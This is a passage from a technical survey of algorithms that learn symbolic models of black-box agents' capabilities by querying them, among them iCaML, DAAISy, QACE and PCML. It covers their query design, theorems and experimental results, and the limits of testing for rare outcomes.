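| Gripper | carries balls between rooms | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | stacks blocks | 4 | 9 | 48 |
| Logistics | delivers packages by truck and plane | 6 | 18 | 68 |
| Rovers | collects samples and takes pictures | 9 | 82 | 370 |
| Freecell | plays a card game | 10 | 100 | 535 |

No query needed more than three actions. Generating a query took less than 25 milliseconds on average in every problem except Freecell, where it took 2.24 seconds. The query totals are far smaller than the 391,530 runs that the adapted version of L\* needed for a small grid world, partly because a deterministic agent has to run each query only once.

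The algorithm also worked on two agents that reported their states as pictures, after Verma and colleagues wrote classifiers to translate the pictures into statements. It learned the correct model of a Sokoban player, which pushes boxes around a warehouse, in 201 queries. It needed 252 queries for a simpler game called Doors, although two actions and ten statements gave that game at most 40 slots. Some of the extra queries may have been ones the agent could not carry out, since those don't settle the slot being tested.

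### Why records of past behaviour can mislead

Many older programs learn the same kind of model from records of an agent at work, without asking it anything. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, argue that this can produce wrong models. Their example is a delivery robot that has only handled blue crates. A program that learns from its records might conclude that the robot can deliver only blue crates. To correct this mistake, someone has to give the robot a crate of another colour.

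In the theory of causation, this is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to take that value. One variable depends on a second if changing the second changes the first while all other variables are held fixed at some set of values. The two loading runs above test for this kind of dependence. Verma and Srivastava point out that the interrogation algorithm intervenes in two ways. It chooses the starting state to learn preconditions and the actions to learn effects. Records of normal work contain neither intervention, since the agent chooses its own actions and circumstances determine where it starts.

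Even with a simulator, an evaluator can't always change one thing alone. Taking a package away from the depot means putting it somewhere else, so a second statement changes too. Verma and Srivastava call this a soft intervention, while a hard intervention changes a single variable. If loading at the depot fails once the package is at the shop, the cause could in principle be its absence from the depot or its presence at the shop. The evaluator can check which by trying a third location.

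*Asking the Right Questions* compares its interrogation algorithm with FAMA, a program that learns from records. Verma and colleagues gave FAMA randomly generated runs of three actions. It sometimes got close to the right model sooner than the interrogation algorithm, but its accuracy then kept rising and falling as more runs came in, so a user would not have known when to stop. When the runs did not cover everything the agent could do, FAMA added preconditions that were not real, much like the requirement for blue crates. Other failures had less to do with passive learning. FAMA ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and it could not learn the Termes problem because it assumes that no precondition requires a statement to be false.

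Passive learning can succeed under the right conditions. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, give algorithms that recover an equivalent model from records of action sequences, even if those records contain only partial information about states and actions, and work out when this is possible. Verma's description of passive learners as "susceptible to learning buggy models" is therefore fair as a warning, but not true of every set of records. If a robot's history happens to include crates of every colour, a program can learn from it that colour makes no difference, but an evaluator who can only watch cannot ensure that the history includes them.

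### Discovering capabilities that have no names

The interrogation algorithm needs a list of the agent's actions, but the listed actions are often not the ones a user cares about. In the Zelda-like game from the first section, the agent's actions are presses of five keyboard keys, while the user wants to know whether the player can defeat the monster Ganon. Verma and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with iCaML, an algorithm that automatically finds such capabilities and then describes them.

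iCaML first gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records every state along the way. It then translates the recorded states from pixels into statements in the user's vocabulary. Many keystrokes leave no trace in the translated record because they change none of these statements, as when the player turns to face another direction. When the statements do change, iCaML stores the change as a candidate capability. For example, a candidate might record that Ganon was alive in cell 5 with the player next to him, and then cell 5 was empty. The algorithm replaces specific things with placeholders, such as "a monster" and "a cell", and merges the candidates that match.

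These descriptions are incomplete. For example, if the player was holding the key each time he defeated Ganon, you can't tell from the records whether he needed it. iCaML fills the gaps by questioning the agent, using the interrogation algorithm to work out the questions. The algorithm produces a starting state and a list of capabilities to carry out from there, but the agent has no command for "defeat Ganon". iCaML therefore turns the list into a series of states that the agent would pass through, and asks the agent whether it can get from each state to the next. The agent tries, using whatever method it normally uses, and answers yes or no.

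Suppose iCaML is comparing two versions of the Ganon capability, one that requires the monster to be alive beforehand and one that requires it to be dead. It starts the agent next to a living Ganon and gives it the goal of reaching the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which would be impossible if Ganon had to be dead already, so iCaML discards the second version.

The agent answers with its own methods, so a "no" means that this agent cannot make the change, even if another agent with the same five keys could. Verma and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on four games: the Zelda-like game, one about cooking pasta, one about pushing blocks into holes, and one about building a snowman. The search agents looked for any sequence of keystrokes that would lead to the requested state. The policy agents followed rules the researchers wrote by hand. The policy agents needed more queries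 in almost every case, because their rules did not lead to many of the requested states, but they answered each query faster because they did not have to search. Both kinds of agent needed more queries as the game's grid got larger.

The proofs for iCaML assume local connectivity, which means that if two simulator states look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from either one to the other. States that differ only in the direction the player faces meet this condition, because he can always turn round. A robot with a cracked wheel would violate it if the vocabulary had no word for the damage, because the states before and after would look identical but the robot could not return to the earlier one. A capability that worked before the damage might then fail in what appears to be the same situation. The algorithm also discovers only capabilities that appear in the initial records.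 Verma and colleagues proved that it eventually finds every capability if the random tasks continue without limit and each capability has some chance of appearing.

The user study described in the first section recruited 108 people online. Half read about capabilities and half about keystrokes. Verma and colleagues discarded the responses of people who failed a check question that contained its own answer, which removed more than a fifth of the participants. They asked the 43 people left in the capability group to match each of six descriptions with one of eight short phrases. All 43 chose correctly for four of the capabilities. For "go next to door", 91% were right. For "pick key", 84% were right and the rest chose "break key". The participants had read the rules of the game first, so the task was easier than it would be for the owner of an unfamiliar robot.

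### When the agent has changed

A software update can make a finished description of an agent wrong. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it can do so only with a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this will schedule samples that the rover can't collect. Most of the old description is probably still right, so they need not question the rover again from scratch. The paper's system, DAAISy, takes the old description and a short record of the agent's current behaviour, works out which parts of the description might have changed, and asks only about those.

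New abilities are easy to notice. If the rover collects a sample with its battery nearly empty, the old precondition must be wrong. More generally, each recorded action limits the possible forms of every statement:

| The statement before and after the action | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| true, then true | required true and unchanged; or not required, and either unchanged or made true |
| true, then false | made false, whether or not the action requires it to be true |
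| false, then true | made true, whether or not the action requires it to be false |
| false, then false | required false and unchanged; or not required, and either unchanged or made false |

DAAISy puts a slot on its list of suspects if the old description gives it a form that the record rules out.

Lost abilities are harder to detect because a record of successes cannot contradict the old description. The updated rover collects samples only with a full battery, which the old description also allows. Nayyar and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator can make the agent take the shortest possible route to its goal. They use the old description to plan the shortest route between the same two states and compare the lengths. If the old plan is to collect the sample straight away but the rover recharges first, the rover has probably lost an ability. DAAISy finds the first action where the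 two routes differ and adds all of that action's slots to the list.

It then questions the agent about each suspect. If the record includes the action in question, DAAISy takes the state in which the agent performed it, removes the statement under test and asks the agent to perform the action again. Otherwise, it generates queries as the interrogation algorithm does.

For the experiments, Nayyar and colleagues used six problems from the planning competition. The agent followed the correct descriptions, and the "old" description was a randomly altered copy. The record of current behaviour was a single sequence of ten actions. When half of the slots had changed, the average numbers of queries were as follows, with the interrogation algorithm stopped at the accuracy that DAAISy reached:

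| Problem | Slots | DAAISy | Interrogation algorithm | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 | 57% |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 9 | 34 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 | 81% |

However, unlike the interrogation algorithm when it runs to the end, DAAISy does not always produce a correct description. It was nearly always right about Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the slots had changed. When more than half had changed, it got at least 70% of the slots right in five of the six problems, while the old description would have been right about fewer than half. When every slot had changed, it got at least half of them right in all six problems.

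DAAISy finds the correct form of any slot it asks about, so its errors come from the slots it leaves out. It can miss a change because ten recorded actions may contain no sign of it. If the rover's battery was full throughout the record, for example, there would be no detour to notice. An evaluator who needs to be sure about the rover would therefore have to collect a longer record or question the rover from scratch. The right choice depends on how much the agent has changed, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Nayyar and colleagues leave deciding when to switch to later work.

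### Agents whose actions can go several ways

The three systems described so far would all struggle with a robot that sometimes drops things. In 2023, Verma and colleagues introduced QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) to handle agents whose actions can have different outcomes. In their example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is at the item's location. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, drains the battery instead with probability 0.2, and has no effect with probability 0.1. Like the interrogation algorithm, QACE receives the names of the robot's capabilities and has to find out what they do.

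A fixed list of steps makes a poor query for this robot. In "pick up the can, move to the dishwasher, put the can in", the later steps make no sense if the robot fails to pick up the can. A QACE query therefore contains a policy, with rules such as "if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, pick up the item" and "if the robot is holding an item away from the dishwasher, go to the dishwasher". Verma and colleagues call this a policy simulation query. It also specifies a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of attempts (five in the experiments).

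Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the number of possible models is infinite. QACE therefore ignores the probabilities at first and learns only what can happen. This leaves a finite number of models, so QACE can fill in slots much as the interrogation algorithm does. For each slot, it creates three versions of the model, picks two, and uses a planner to find a policy that leads to a point where their predictions differ. Because the robot's actions can have several outcomes, an ordinary plan might miss that point, so the planner looks for a policy that is guaranteed to reach it whichever outcomes occur.

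Suppose QACE is testing how "the robot has charge" relates to moving, and has found a state in which the robot can move. The robot has charge in that state, which rules out the version in which it must have none. QACE then asks the robot to move from a state that differs only in that the battery is flat. The robot fails, which rules out the version in which charge makes no difference. QACE keeps the remaining version, in which the robot must have charge, and uses it when testing the next statement, such as whether the robot has to be at the place it is leaving.

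Finding a state in which a capability works can be difficult, and in the worst case the number of states to try grows exponentially. QACE uses what it has learned to make the search easier. Once it has learned when the robot can move, it can send the robot around the café without wasting runs on failed moves, and collect new states in which to try the other capabilities.

After learning the possible effects, QACE estimates their probabilities by counting. If the robot picked up the item in 35 out of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.7. This needs no extra runs, because the earlier queries already include many attempts. According to Verma and colleagues, the number of attempts for each capability is at least twice the number of statements times the number of attempts per query. For the café robot, with five statements, that minimum is 50. An estimate of 0.7 from 50 attempts is typically off by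 about 0.06.

Verma and colleagues proved two results about when QACE gets the right answer:

- If every statement in the evaluator's vocabulary is one on which the agent's true model relies, QACE learns no false preconditions or effects. If the vocabulary also includes all the statements in the true model, QACE misses none.
- The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of attempts per query grows without limit, provided that the effects are identifiable. This means that from at least one state, each possible effect leads to a different result.

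A command's effects are not identifiable if they look the same from every possible starting state. Suppose a "dock" command either takes a robot to its charger or does nothing. If the robot is already at the charger, both effects look the same. They look different from any other start, so they are identifiable as long as such a start exists. In practice, QACE also has to see each effect at least once, so it may miss a rare one.

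The experiments used five agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver whose tyres may go flat, a rescue robot and a controller for several lifts. Each had between two and ten capabilities. QACE learned a model of each agent from one problem with at most seven objects, and Verma and colleagues tested the learned models on problems with about twice as many. The variational distance between the learned and true models was close to zero for all five agents.

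Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, a 2021 method in which an agent learns about its world by setting itself random goals and trying to reach them. One version of GLIB learns rules about particular objects and the other learns general rules. The comparison covered four agents, because the café robot's software was incompatible with GLIB. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as the object-specific version to reach the accuracy at which that version stopped improving. After learning something false, the object-specific version often kept making the same plan and so never detected the error. The general version took so long to choose its goals that it had made few attempts by the four-hour limit. GLIB had a slightly better learning time than QACE on one agent, the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot's having only two capabilities, although their appendix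 lists four.

The errors in this comparison are on a different scale from the variational distance. GLIB may learn several rules for the same capability, so Verma and colleagues could not calculate the usual distance for it. They took 3,500 random transitions, drew one outcome from the learned model for each, and counted how often it differed from the agent's actual outcome. Even a perfect model would often differ, because the two outcomes are drawn separately at random. For the café robot's attempts to pick things up, a perfect model would disagree 46% of the time. This measure can therefore rank methods, but it does not show how far a model is from the truth.

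GLIB was designed for agents that explore on their own behalf, and Verma and colleagues chose it because they knew of no other method that generated questions for agents of this kind. The test agents also suited QACE, because four of the five came from planning benchmarks or were modelled on them, and these benchmarks use the same sort of preconditions and effects that QACE learns. An agent that does not fit this notation would be a harder test. Suppose the café robot picks up a can nine times in ten from a low table but only five times in ten from a high one. QACE gives each capability a single set of probabilities, so its estimate would fall between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how many of its queries used each table, and would be wrong for both. The method that Bramblett and colleagues published in December 2025 allows for such differences by giving a capability separate probabilities under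 separate conditions.

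## How the December 2025 method chooses starting states and intents

In December 2025, Bramblett and colleagues published Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), which needs less advance information about the agent than the earlier systems. QACE, the 2023 method of Verma and colleagues, needed the names of the agent's capabilities as input, whereas PCML discovers the capabilities during testing. PCML also allows different probabilities for different conditions, and a condition can be any combination of statements.

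This freedom makes the hypothesis space enormous. Three statements allow 256 conditions, and 13 allow 2⁸¹⁹², a number with 2,467 digits. That is too many to list and eliminate one by one, so PCML keeps only two models that fit all the data so far. The pessimistic model predicts only what the evaluator has already observed, and the optimistic model extends those predictions to every case the data do not rule out. PCML aims each query at a situation where the two models predict different results.

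### The steps of the algorithm

PCML works as follows:

1. Take a random walk through the simulator and record the states along the way.
2. Turn the changes that occurred on the walk into a list of intents.
3. For each intent, group the states in which the agent has tried it by what happened there.
4. Build the pessimistic and optimistic models from these groups.
5. From the current starting state, search for a policy whose results the two models predict differently.
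6. Have the agent carry out that policy 25 times.
7. Translate the new records into the user's vocabulary, add them to the data, and add any new intents to the list.
8. Choose the next starting state and go back to step 3.

The loop ends when 20 queries in a row add nothing new, or when time runs out. PCML then returns the pessimistic model.

The random walk uses the primitive actions that the simulator lists, so it doesn't require running the agent. PCML compares each state on the walk with the next and records which statements became true or false. If "location 1 is clean" became true, it becomes an intent. PCML then creates the same intent for every other object of the same type, so in a building with three locations, one location becoming clean gives three intents. In a world with four blocks, one block landing on another gives 12 intents, because any of the four could sit on any of the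 other three.

Bramblett and colleagues chose this procedure to avoid intents that the vocabulary can express but nobody could achieve, such as "the charger is inside the vacuum". Some impossible intents can still get through. For example, "location 3 is clean" goes on the list even if location 3 is behind a locked door. The procedure can also miss intents, because a change that has never happened in the simulator doesn't produce one. PCML repeats the procedure on each new batch of data, so if the robot first opens a door during the tenth query, "the door is open" becomes an intent at that point.

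The agent may pass through many states while trying to achieve an intent, but PCML stores only the starting state, the intent, and the ending state. The evaluator can limit how many times the abstract state may change before the record stops, which affects what the model will contain. Suppose the robot has to fetch the vacuum before it can clean. With a tight limit, the record may end as soon as the robot picks up the vacuum, and the model will list "the robot has the vacuum" as the outcome of asking for a clean floor. With no limit, the record covers the whole attempt, including any side effects.

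### The pessimistic and optimistic models

To keep the numbers small, suppose a cleaning robot always does the same thing from the same starting state, and cleaning changes only the floor. Three statements about the robot can each be true or false: it has the vacuum, it is charged, and it is at the charger. So there are eight starting states in which location 1 is dirty. The evaluator has seen the robot clean location 1 from three of them.

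| Vacuum in hand | Charged | At the charger | Seen so far | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | cleans | cleans | cleans |
| yes | yes | no | cleans | cleans | cleans |
| yes | no | yes | cleans | cleans | cleans |
| yes | no | no | untested | no change | cleans |
| no | yes | yes | untested | no change | cleans |
| no | yes | no | untested | no change | cleans |
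| no | no | yes | untested | no change | cleans |
| no | no | no | untested | no change | cleans |

The pessimistic condition accepts the three states in which the robot has cleaned. The optimistic condition accepts all eight, because the robot has not yet done anything else from any of them. The two models differ on the other five states.

The pessimistic model is already correct. Its three states are exactly those that satisfy the condition from the first section, "the robot has the vacuum, and it is either charged or at the charger". But the evaluator can't know this yet, because a robot that cleans from all eight states would have produced the same data.

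New tests bring the two models closer together. If the robot fails from a fourth state, the optimistic condition for cleaning shrinks to seven states. If it succeeds, the pessimistic condition grows to four. If it does something that neither model predicts, such as knocking over a lamp, that state starts a new group with its own rule.

Two states belong to the same group only if the same set of outcomes has occurred in both. Suppose the robot sometimes drains its battery when it cleans from one starting state but has never done so from another. If PCML put both states in one group, the pessimistic model would predict a flat battery in a state where nobody had observed one. When there are several groups, each group's optimistic condition accepts every state except those in the other groups.

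### Scoring a query

Now suppose the robot starts charged, away from the charger, with the vacuum in hand and location 1 dirty. The evaluator wants to know whether the robot can clean without the vacuum. The robot must first put the vacuum away, so the query has two steps. The evaluator first gives it the intent "the robot does not have the vacuum" and then "location 1 is clean".

Suppose earlier data show that the robot manages to put the vacuum away 80% of the time and otherwise nothing changes. Both models then agree about the first step. After it, the robot is without the vacuum with probability 0.8, which is one of the five disputed states, and still has the vacuum with probability 0.2. They disagree about the second step:

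| State at the end of the query | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no vacuum, location 1 dirty | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| no vacuum, location 1 clean | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| vacuum in hand, location 1 clean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

PCML's exact search scores this disagreement by the total variation distance from the first section:

$$\delta_{TV}(\rho_1,\rho_2)=\frac12\sum_{s}\left|\rho_1(s)-\rho_2(s)\right|=\frac12(0.8+0.8+0)=0.8$$

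Here *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the two models' probabilities for each end state. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same event. If the two models were equally likely to be right, someone who saw the result of one run could pick the right model 90% of the time.

A query with a low score can still be useful, because the agent repeats it 25 times. If the robot reached the disputed state in only one run in ten, the distance would be 0.1, but the chance of at least one of the 25 runs reaching it would be 93%.

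The distance depends on what the models predict will happen, so it can be zero even when their conditions disagree. Suppose location 1 is already clean when the robot puts the vacuum away. The optimistic model predicts that the robot will make the floor clean and the pessimistic model predicts no change, but both predictions describe the same state, so nothing directs the search to test the robot there. If the robot drains its battery whenever someone asks it to clean a clean floor, PCML will discover this only by chance.

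Bramblett and colleagues turn the choice of a query into a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which each action changes the state with known probabilities and earns a reward. They call it the distinguishing MDP:

- A state is a pair of probability distributions. Each distribution gives one model's prediction of where the agent will be by then.
- In the initial state, both distributions put the agent in the query's starting state with certainty.
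- An action is a capability *c*.
- After each action, each model *M* updates its own distribution by the formula

$$\rho'(s')=\sum_{s}P_M(s'\mid s,c)\,\rho(s)$$

- The reward is the distance between the two distributions.

In the example, putting the vacuum away earns nothing and cleaning earns 0.8. The one-step planner that Hassoon and Dredze studied would assign putting the vacuum away a value of zero and might never choose it. PCML can plan up to 20 capabilities ahead, so it assigns value to steps that only prepare for a test. The same process works for any two models of the agent, and Bramblett and colleagues note that an evaluator could use it to compare other hypotheses.

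### Searching for the best query

With ten capabilities and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. PCML searches them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that, as Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) recount in their review *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, researchers first developed for programs that play Go. The search builds a tree of possible sequences in repeated rounds of four phases:

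1. Selection: follow the existing tree from the starting state to its edge.
2. Expansion: add a capability that the search has not yet tried at that point.
3. Simulation: continue from there with randomly chosen capabilities.
4. Backpropagation: use the resulting score to update the values along the path.

PCML runs 1,000 of these rounds for each query. The technique can stop after any round and return the best plan so far.

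During selection, PCML uses a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each state in the tree, it chooses the capability *c* with the highest value of

$$d(c)+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m(c)}}$$

Here *d*(*c*) is the current estimate of how much disagreement will follow from using capability *c* in that state. The search has visited the state *m* times and tried the capability there *m*(*c*) times, and *κ* is a constant that Bramblett and colleagues set to √2. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls the two terms exploitation and exploration. The first favours choices that have done well, and the second gives a bonus to choices the search has seldom tried.

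Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It has tried capability A 90 times, with an average value of 0.6, and capability B 10 times, with an average of 0.3. The formula gives 0.92 for A and 1.26 for B, so the search tries B next, even though B's average is lower. If it had tried A 60 times and B 40 times with the same averages, the values would be 0.99 and 0.78, and it would choose A.

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the formula in 2006 in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapting a rule for choosing between slot machines. They pointed out that if a search can ignore half of the actions at every step, the work is halved for each step. Over 20 steps, that reduces the work by a factor of about a million. They also proved that the chance of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

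That proof does not fully cover PCML. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the exploration bonus by the number of steps. Under the proof, the constant should be √2 for a single step but about 28 for 20 steps. PCML also passes the best value back up the tree, whereas Kocsis and Szepesvári used averages. The search may therefore settle on a query that is not the best available, which would waste some agent runs but would not add false data. If the search finds no distinguishing policy, PCML runs a random one.

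### The exact and sampled versions

Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of the search. PCML-E, the exact version, keeps the full pair of distributions at each point in the tree. To make this fast, it stores each state as a string of bits, one per statement, and leaves out states with zero probability. It stores each condition as a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", or as the negation of such a list. It can then use a few operations on whole strings to check whether a state satisfies a clause.

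PCML-E adds up the distances along the path, so a sequence that separates the models early scores higher than one that separates them equally well but only at the end. Because it tracks every possible state at once, it chooses the next capability without knowing which state the agent will be in, so its plan is effectively a fixed sequence.

To save time, PCML-E discards a new point in the tree if its possible states are the same as those at an existing point, even if their probabilities differ. In the example, if the evaluator asked the robot to put the vacuum away twice instead of once before asking it to clean, the chance of reaching the disputed state would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. But PCML-E would discard the second attempt because it doesn't change which states are possible.

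PCML-S, the sampled version, follows one possible state at a time. If the agent produces an outcome that only one of the two models gives any probability, the other model must be wrong, so there is no need to plan further. The search therefore continues only from outcomes that have nonzero probability under both models.

At each step, PCML-S draws the next state from an equal mixture of the two models' predictions. It gives a reward of 1 if only one model allows that state, and 0 otherwise. For a single step, the expected reward is

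$$\delta_{SD}(\rho_1,\rho_2)=\sum_{s\in\Delta}\left(\tfrac12\rho_1(s)+\tfrac12\rho_2(s)\right)$$

where Δ is the set of states to which exactly one model gives any probability. For the vacuum query, Δ contains the two states without the vacuum, and the score is again 0.8. The two measures differ when both models predict the same outcomes in different proportions. If one gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, the total variation distance is 0.4, but PCML-S gives a score of zero.

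Because PCML-S plans for individual states, its policy can depend on what the agent does. For example, it could ask the cleaning robot to put the vacuum away if the robot has it, and to clean if not. This policy gives the robot a second try when the first fails, and reaches the disputed state within three steps with probability 0.96. PCML-S was the more accurate version in most experiments.

### Why the search costs no agent runs

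Both versions search entirely inside the two learned models, comparing thousands of simulated sequences without running the agent. Only the chosen query uses up the testing budget. PCML-E tries three random continuations in each of its 1,000 rounds, so choosing a single query would take 3,000 runs if the agent had to carry them out. At the average price per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, those runs would cost more than $5,500, compared with about $46 for the 25 runs of the query itself.

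The plan's reliability depends on the accuracy of the models used to find it. If the robot has put the vacuum away in two out of two attempts, both models will predict that it always succeeds, and the query may reach the disputed state less often than predicted. The 25 runs then correct the estimate. The models agree about the steps of a distinguishing plan that come before the point of disagreement, so the evaluator usually has some data on each of those steps.

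*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) later applied a similar approach to a robot that learns about its own actions. Its method, OHCAM, keeps several hypotheses about each action and gives each one a probability. It draws a complete model from these hypotheses, simulates a series of actions in that model, and scores each action by how much the hypotheses disagree about the result. It compares many such series, has the robot carry out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again. PCML plans less often because it runs a whole policy 25 times before choosing another. OHCAM can replan after a single action because it assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state.

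Jewett and colleagues also tested whether OHCAM's choice of actions helps other learning programs. They gave the data OHCAM had collected to methods that learn from fixed records. These methods solved more planning problems than when they learned from the same number of randomly chosen actions, so the benefit came partly from the data and not only from how OHCAM processed them.

### Running the query and updating the models

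In the vacuum query, about 20 of the 25 runs should reach the state without the vacuum, and the robot fails to clean in all of them. PCML puts this state in a new group, in which nothing changes, and the optimistic condition for cleaning shrinks from eight states to seven. The models now differ on four states. In the other five or so runs, the robot still has the vacuum and cleans as before, which adds data on a state the evaluator already knows about.

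PCML records a result for every capability in a run, so 25 two-step runs add 50 transitions. The first-step transitions also improve the estimate of how often the robot manages to put the vacuum away. Once the robot has failed from all five disputed states, both conditions hold in the same three states, and no query about cleaning from a dirty start can distinguish the models.

In larger problems, the models may never agree completely. Some combinations of statements are impossible, such as a robot holding the vacuum while the vacuum is in the cupboard. The agent can never reach such a state, so the optimistic model will always include it. This is one reason the method stops in practice after 20 queries without new information. Those 20 queries take 500 runs, which cost more than $900 at the leaderboard's average.

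### Where each query starts

The tree search decides what to ask the agent to do, but not where the query begins. PCML chooses the starting state beforehand, from the states in which the previous query ended. It favours those from which it has recorded few transitions:

$$P(s)=\frac{n_{\max}+1-n(s)}{\sum_{s'}\left(n_{\max}+1-n(s')\right)}$$

Here *n*(*s*) is the number of recorded transitions that begin in state *s*, and *n*ₘₐₓ is the largest such number among the candidates. Suppose the last query ended in three states, with 40, 10 and 1 recorded transitions. Their weights are 1, 31 and 40, so PCML chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 43% and 56%.

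Bramblett and colleagues describe these probabilities as inversely proportional to the visit counts, but the formula subtracts the count instead of dividing by it. In the example, inverse proportion would give 2%, 9% and 89%. The actual rule mostly avoids the most visited state and distinguishes less between the other two.

PCML returns the simulator to its original reset state if the previous query ended only where it began, which suggests that the agent is stuck, or if that query ended more than a set number of simulator steps from the reset state (100 in the experiments). Otherwise, each query starts where an earlier one finished, so a series of queries can reach situations too far away for a single plan of 20 capabilities.

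This rule takes hardly any computation, but the number of visits is only a rough guide to what remains unknown. More tests from a state the agent has visited once may reveal nothing new, and a state with 40 recorded transitions may still have an untested intent. An evaluator could instead run the tree search from every candidate state and choose the one with the largest predicted disagreement. That would take more computing time but no extra agent runs.

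### What the theorems guarantee

Bramblett and colleagues proved five theorems about PCML. Theorem 1 is about soundness and completeness. A model is sound if every transition it allows is in the data, and complete if it allows every transition in the data. The paper states that the optimistic model is sound and that the pessimistic model is both sound and complete, but the proof shows that both models are complete and only the pessimistic one is sound. The proof must be right about this, since the optimistic model in the table above allows the robot to clean from five states where nobody has tested it.

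Theorem 2 shows that if the user's vocabulary can express the agent's behaviour, some finite set of further transitions would make the two models agree, since a finite vocabulary describes a finite number of states. But a finite set can still be too large to test. With 13 statements, testing ten intents at the 204,800 runs each given in the first section would take about two million runs. None of the five theorems gives the number of queries PCML will need.

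Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, show why a general limit on the number of tests would be hard to obtain. They studied programs that learn from records of successful plans, for agents whose actions always have the same result in the same state. They required the learned model to be safe, meaning that any plan based on it works exactly as the model predicts. In one example, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A safe model must not allow the treatment for such a patient until the records show what happens.

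They proved that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of statements in a condition. For *F* statements in total and conditions of up to *n* statements, the lower bound contains the factor (*F*/3*n*)ⁿ. With 90 statements, this factor is 30 for conditions with one statement and 1,000 for conditions with three. The bound applies to records drawn at random, so an evaluator who chooses the tests may need fewer. But long conditions are still hard to learn, because they affect the outcome only when the right combination of statements holds. Mordoch and colleagues made learning practical by fixing a maximum length for conditions and excluding most uses of "or", restrictions that PCML does not have.

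By Theorem 3, if the two models agree, they are also equivalent to the agent's true model, provided that the vocabulary is adequate and the evaluator has seen every possible effect of each capability in each state. Taken literally, the second condition means that the data are already complete, which would leave the theorem with little to prove. The proof relies on a more useful assumption, that the evaluator has seen every possible outcome of each test the agent has tried. Any missing transition must then come from an untested pair of a state and an intent. The two models disagree about every such pair, so if they agree everywhere, no transition is missing.

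Theorem 5 extends this to any other model that allows every observed transition. Such a model lies between the pessimistic and optimistic ones, so if those two are the same, it must be the same too. The theorem's wording omits the requirement to have seen every effect, but its proof assumes a complete set of data. The conclusion would be false without that assumption. For example, if the robot sometimes knocks over a lamp while cleaning but never did so during testing, the pessimistic and optimistic models would agree but wrongly omit that effect.

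### When the vocabulary is inadequate

If the vocabulary has no word for wetness and the floor was wet in seven of the 25 runs, PCML will record a success rate of 72% for the robot that fails on wet floors. The rate would be much lower in a building with wet floors. Both models contain the 72% figure, so the search finds no difference between them that would prompt more tests.

The same problem arises if the agent's behaviour depends on something that happened earlier. A robot that has just bumped into a wall may drive more slowly for the next ten minutes, but PCML treats the robot as being in the same state before and after the bump if "the robot is charged and has the vacuum" is true both times. The result then depends on how the agent reached that state during testing, and repeating the query would only make the evaluator more confident in a figure that applies to that route.

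Agreement between the two models therefore can't show that the vocabulary is adequate. An evaluator who suspects a missing statement has to look for it another way, such as by comparing the raw simulator states of successful and failed runs.

### When 25 runs miss an outcome

The requirement to have seen every possible outcome is also hard to meet. An outcome with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never appearing in *n* independent runs. For a one-in-fifty outcome and 25 runs, that is 0.98²⁵, or the 60% given in the first section. If 100 pairs of a state and an intent each had one such outcome, the evaluator would miss about 60 of them.

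Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this kind of question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate and checks whether there are enough trials to conclude that the true rate is below it. If an outcome has not appeared in 25 runs, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 11%. Concluding that it is below 2% would take 149 runs without the outcome.

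| Runs from the same state | Chance of missing an outcome with probability 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 149 | 5% |

The 25 runs all begin at the query's starting state, so the evaluator has fewer observations of a state that the agent reaches partway through. If only one run in five reaches that state, the evaluator observes it about five times and has a 90% chance of missing the outcome.

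The way PCML chooses queries makes this worse. Once the agent has tried an intent in some state, both models contain the same outcomes for it and no longer differ there. The search then moves on to other states, because Bramblett and colleagues designed PCML to look for new transitions instead of repeating known ones. PCML may still return to the state on the way to another, and any new outcome will go into both models. But it does not plan such visits, however few runs the state has had. An evaluator worried about rare accidents would have to set aside part of the budget to repeat the tests that matter most.

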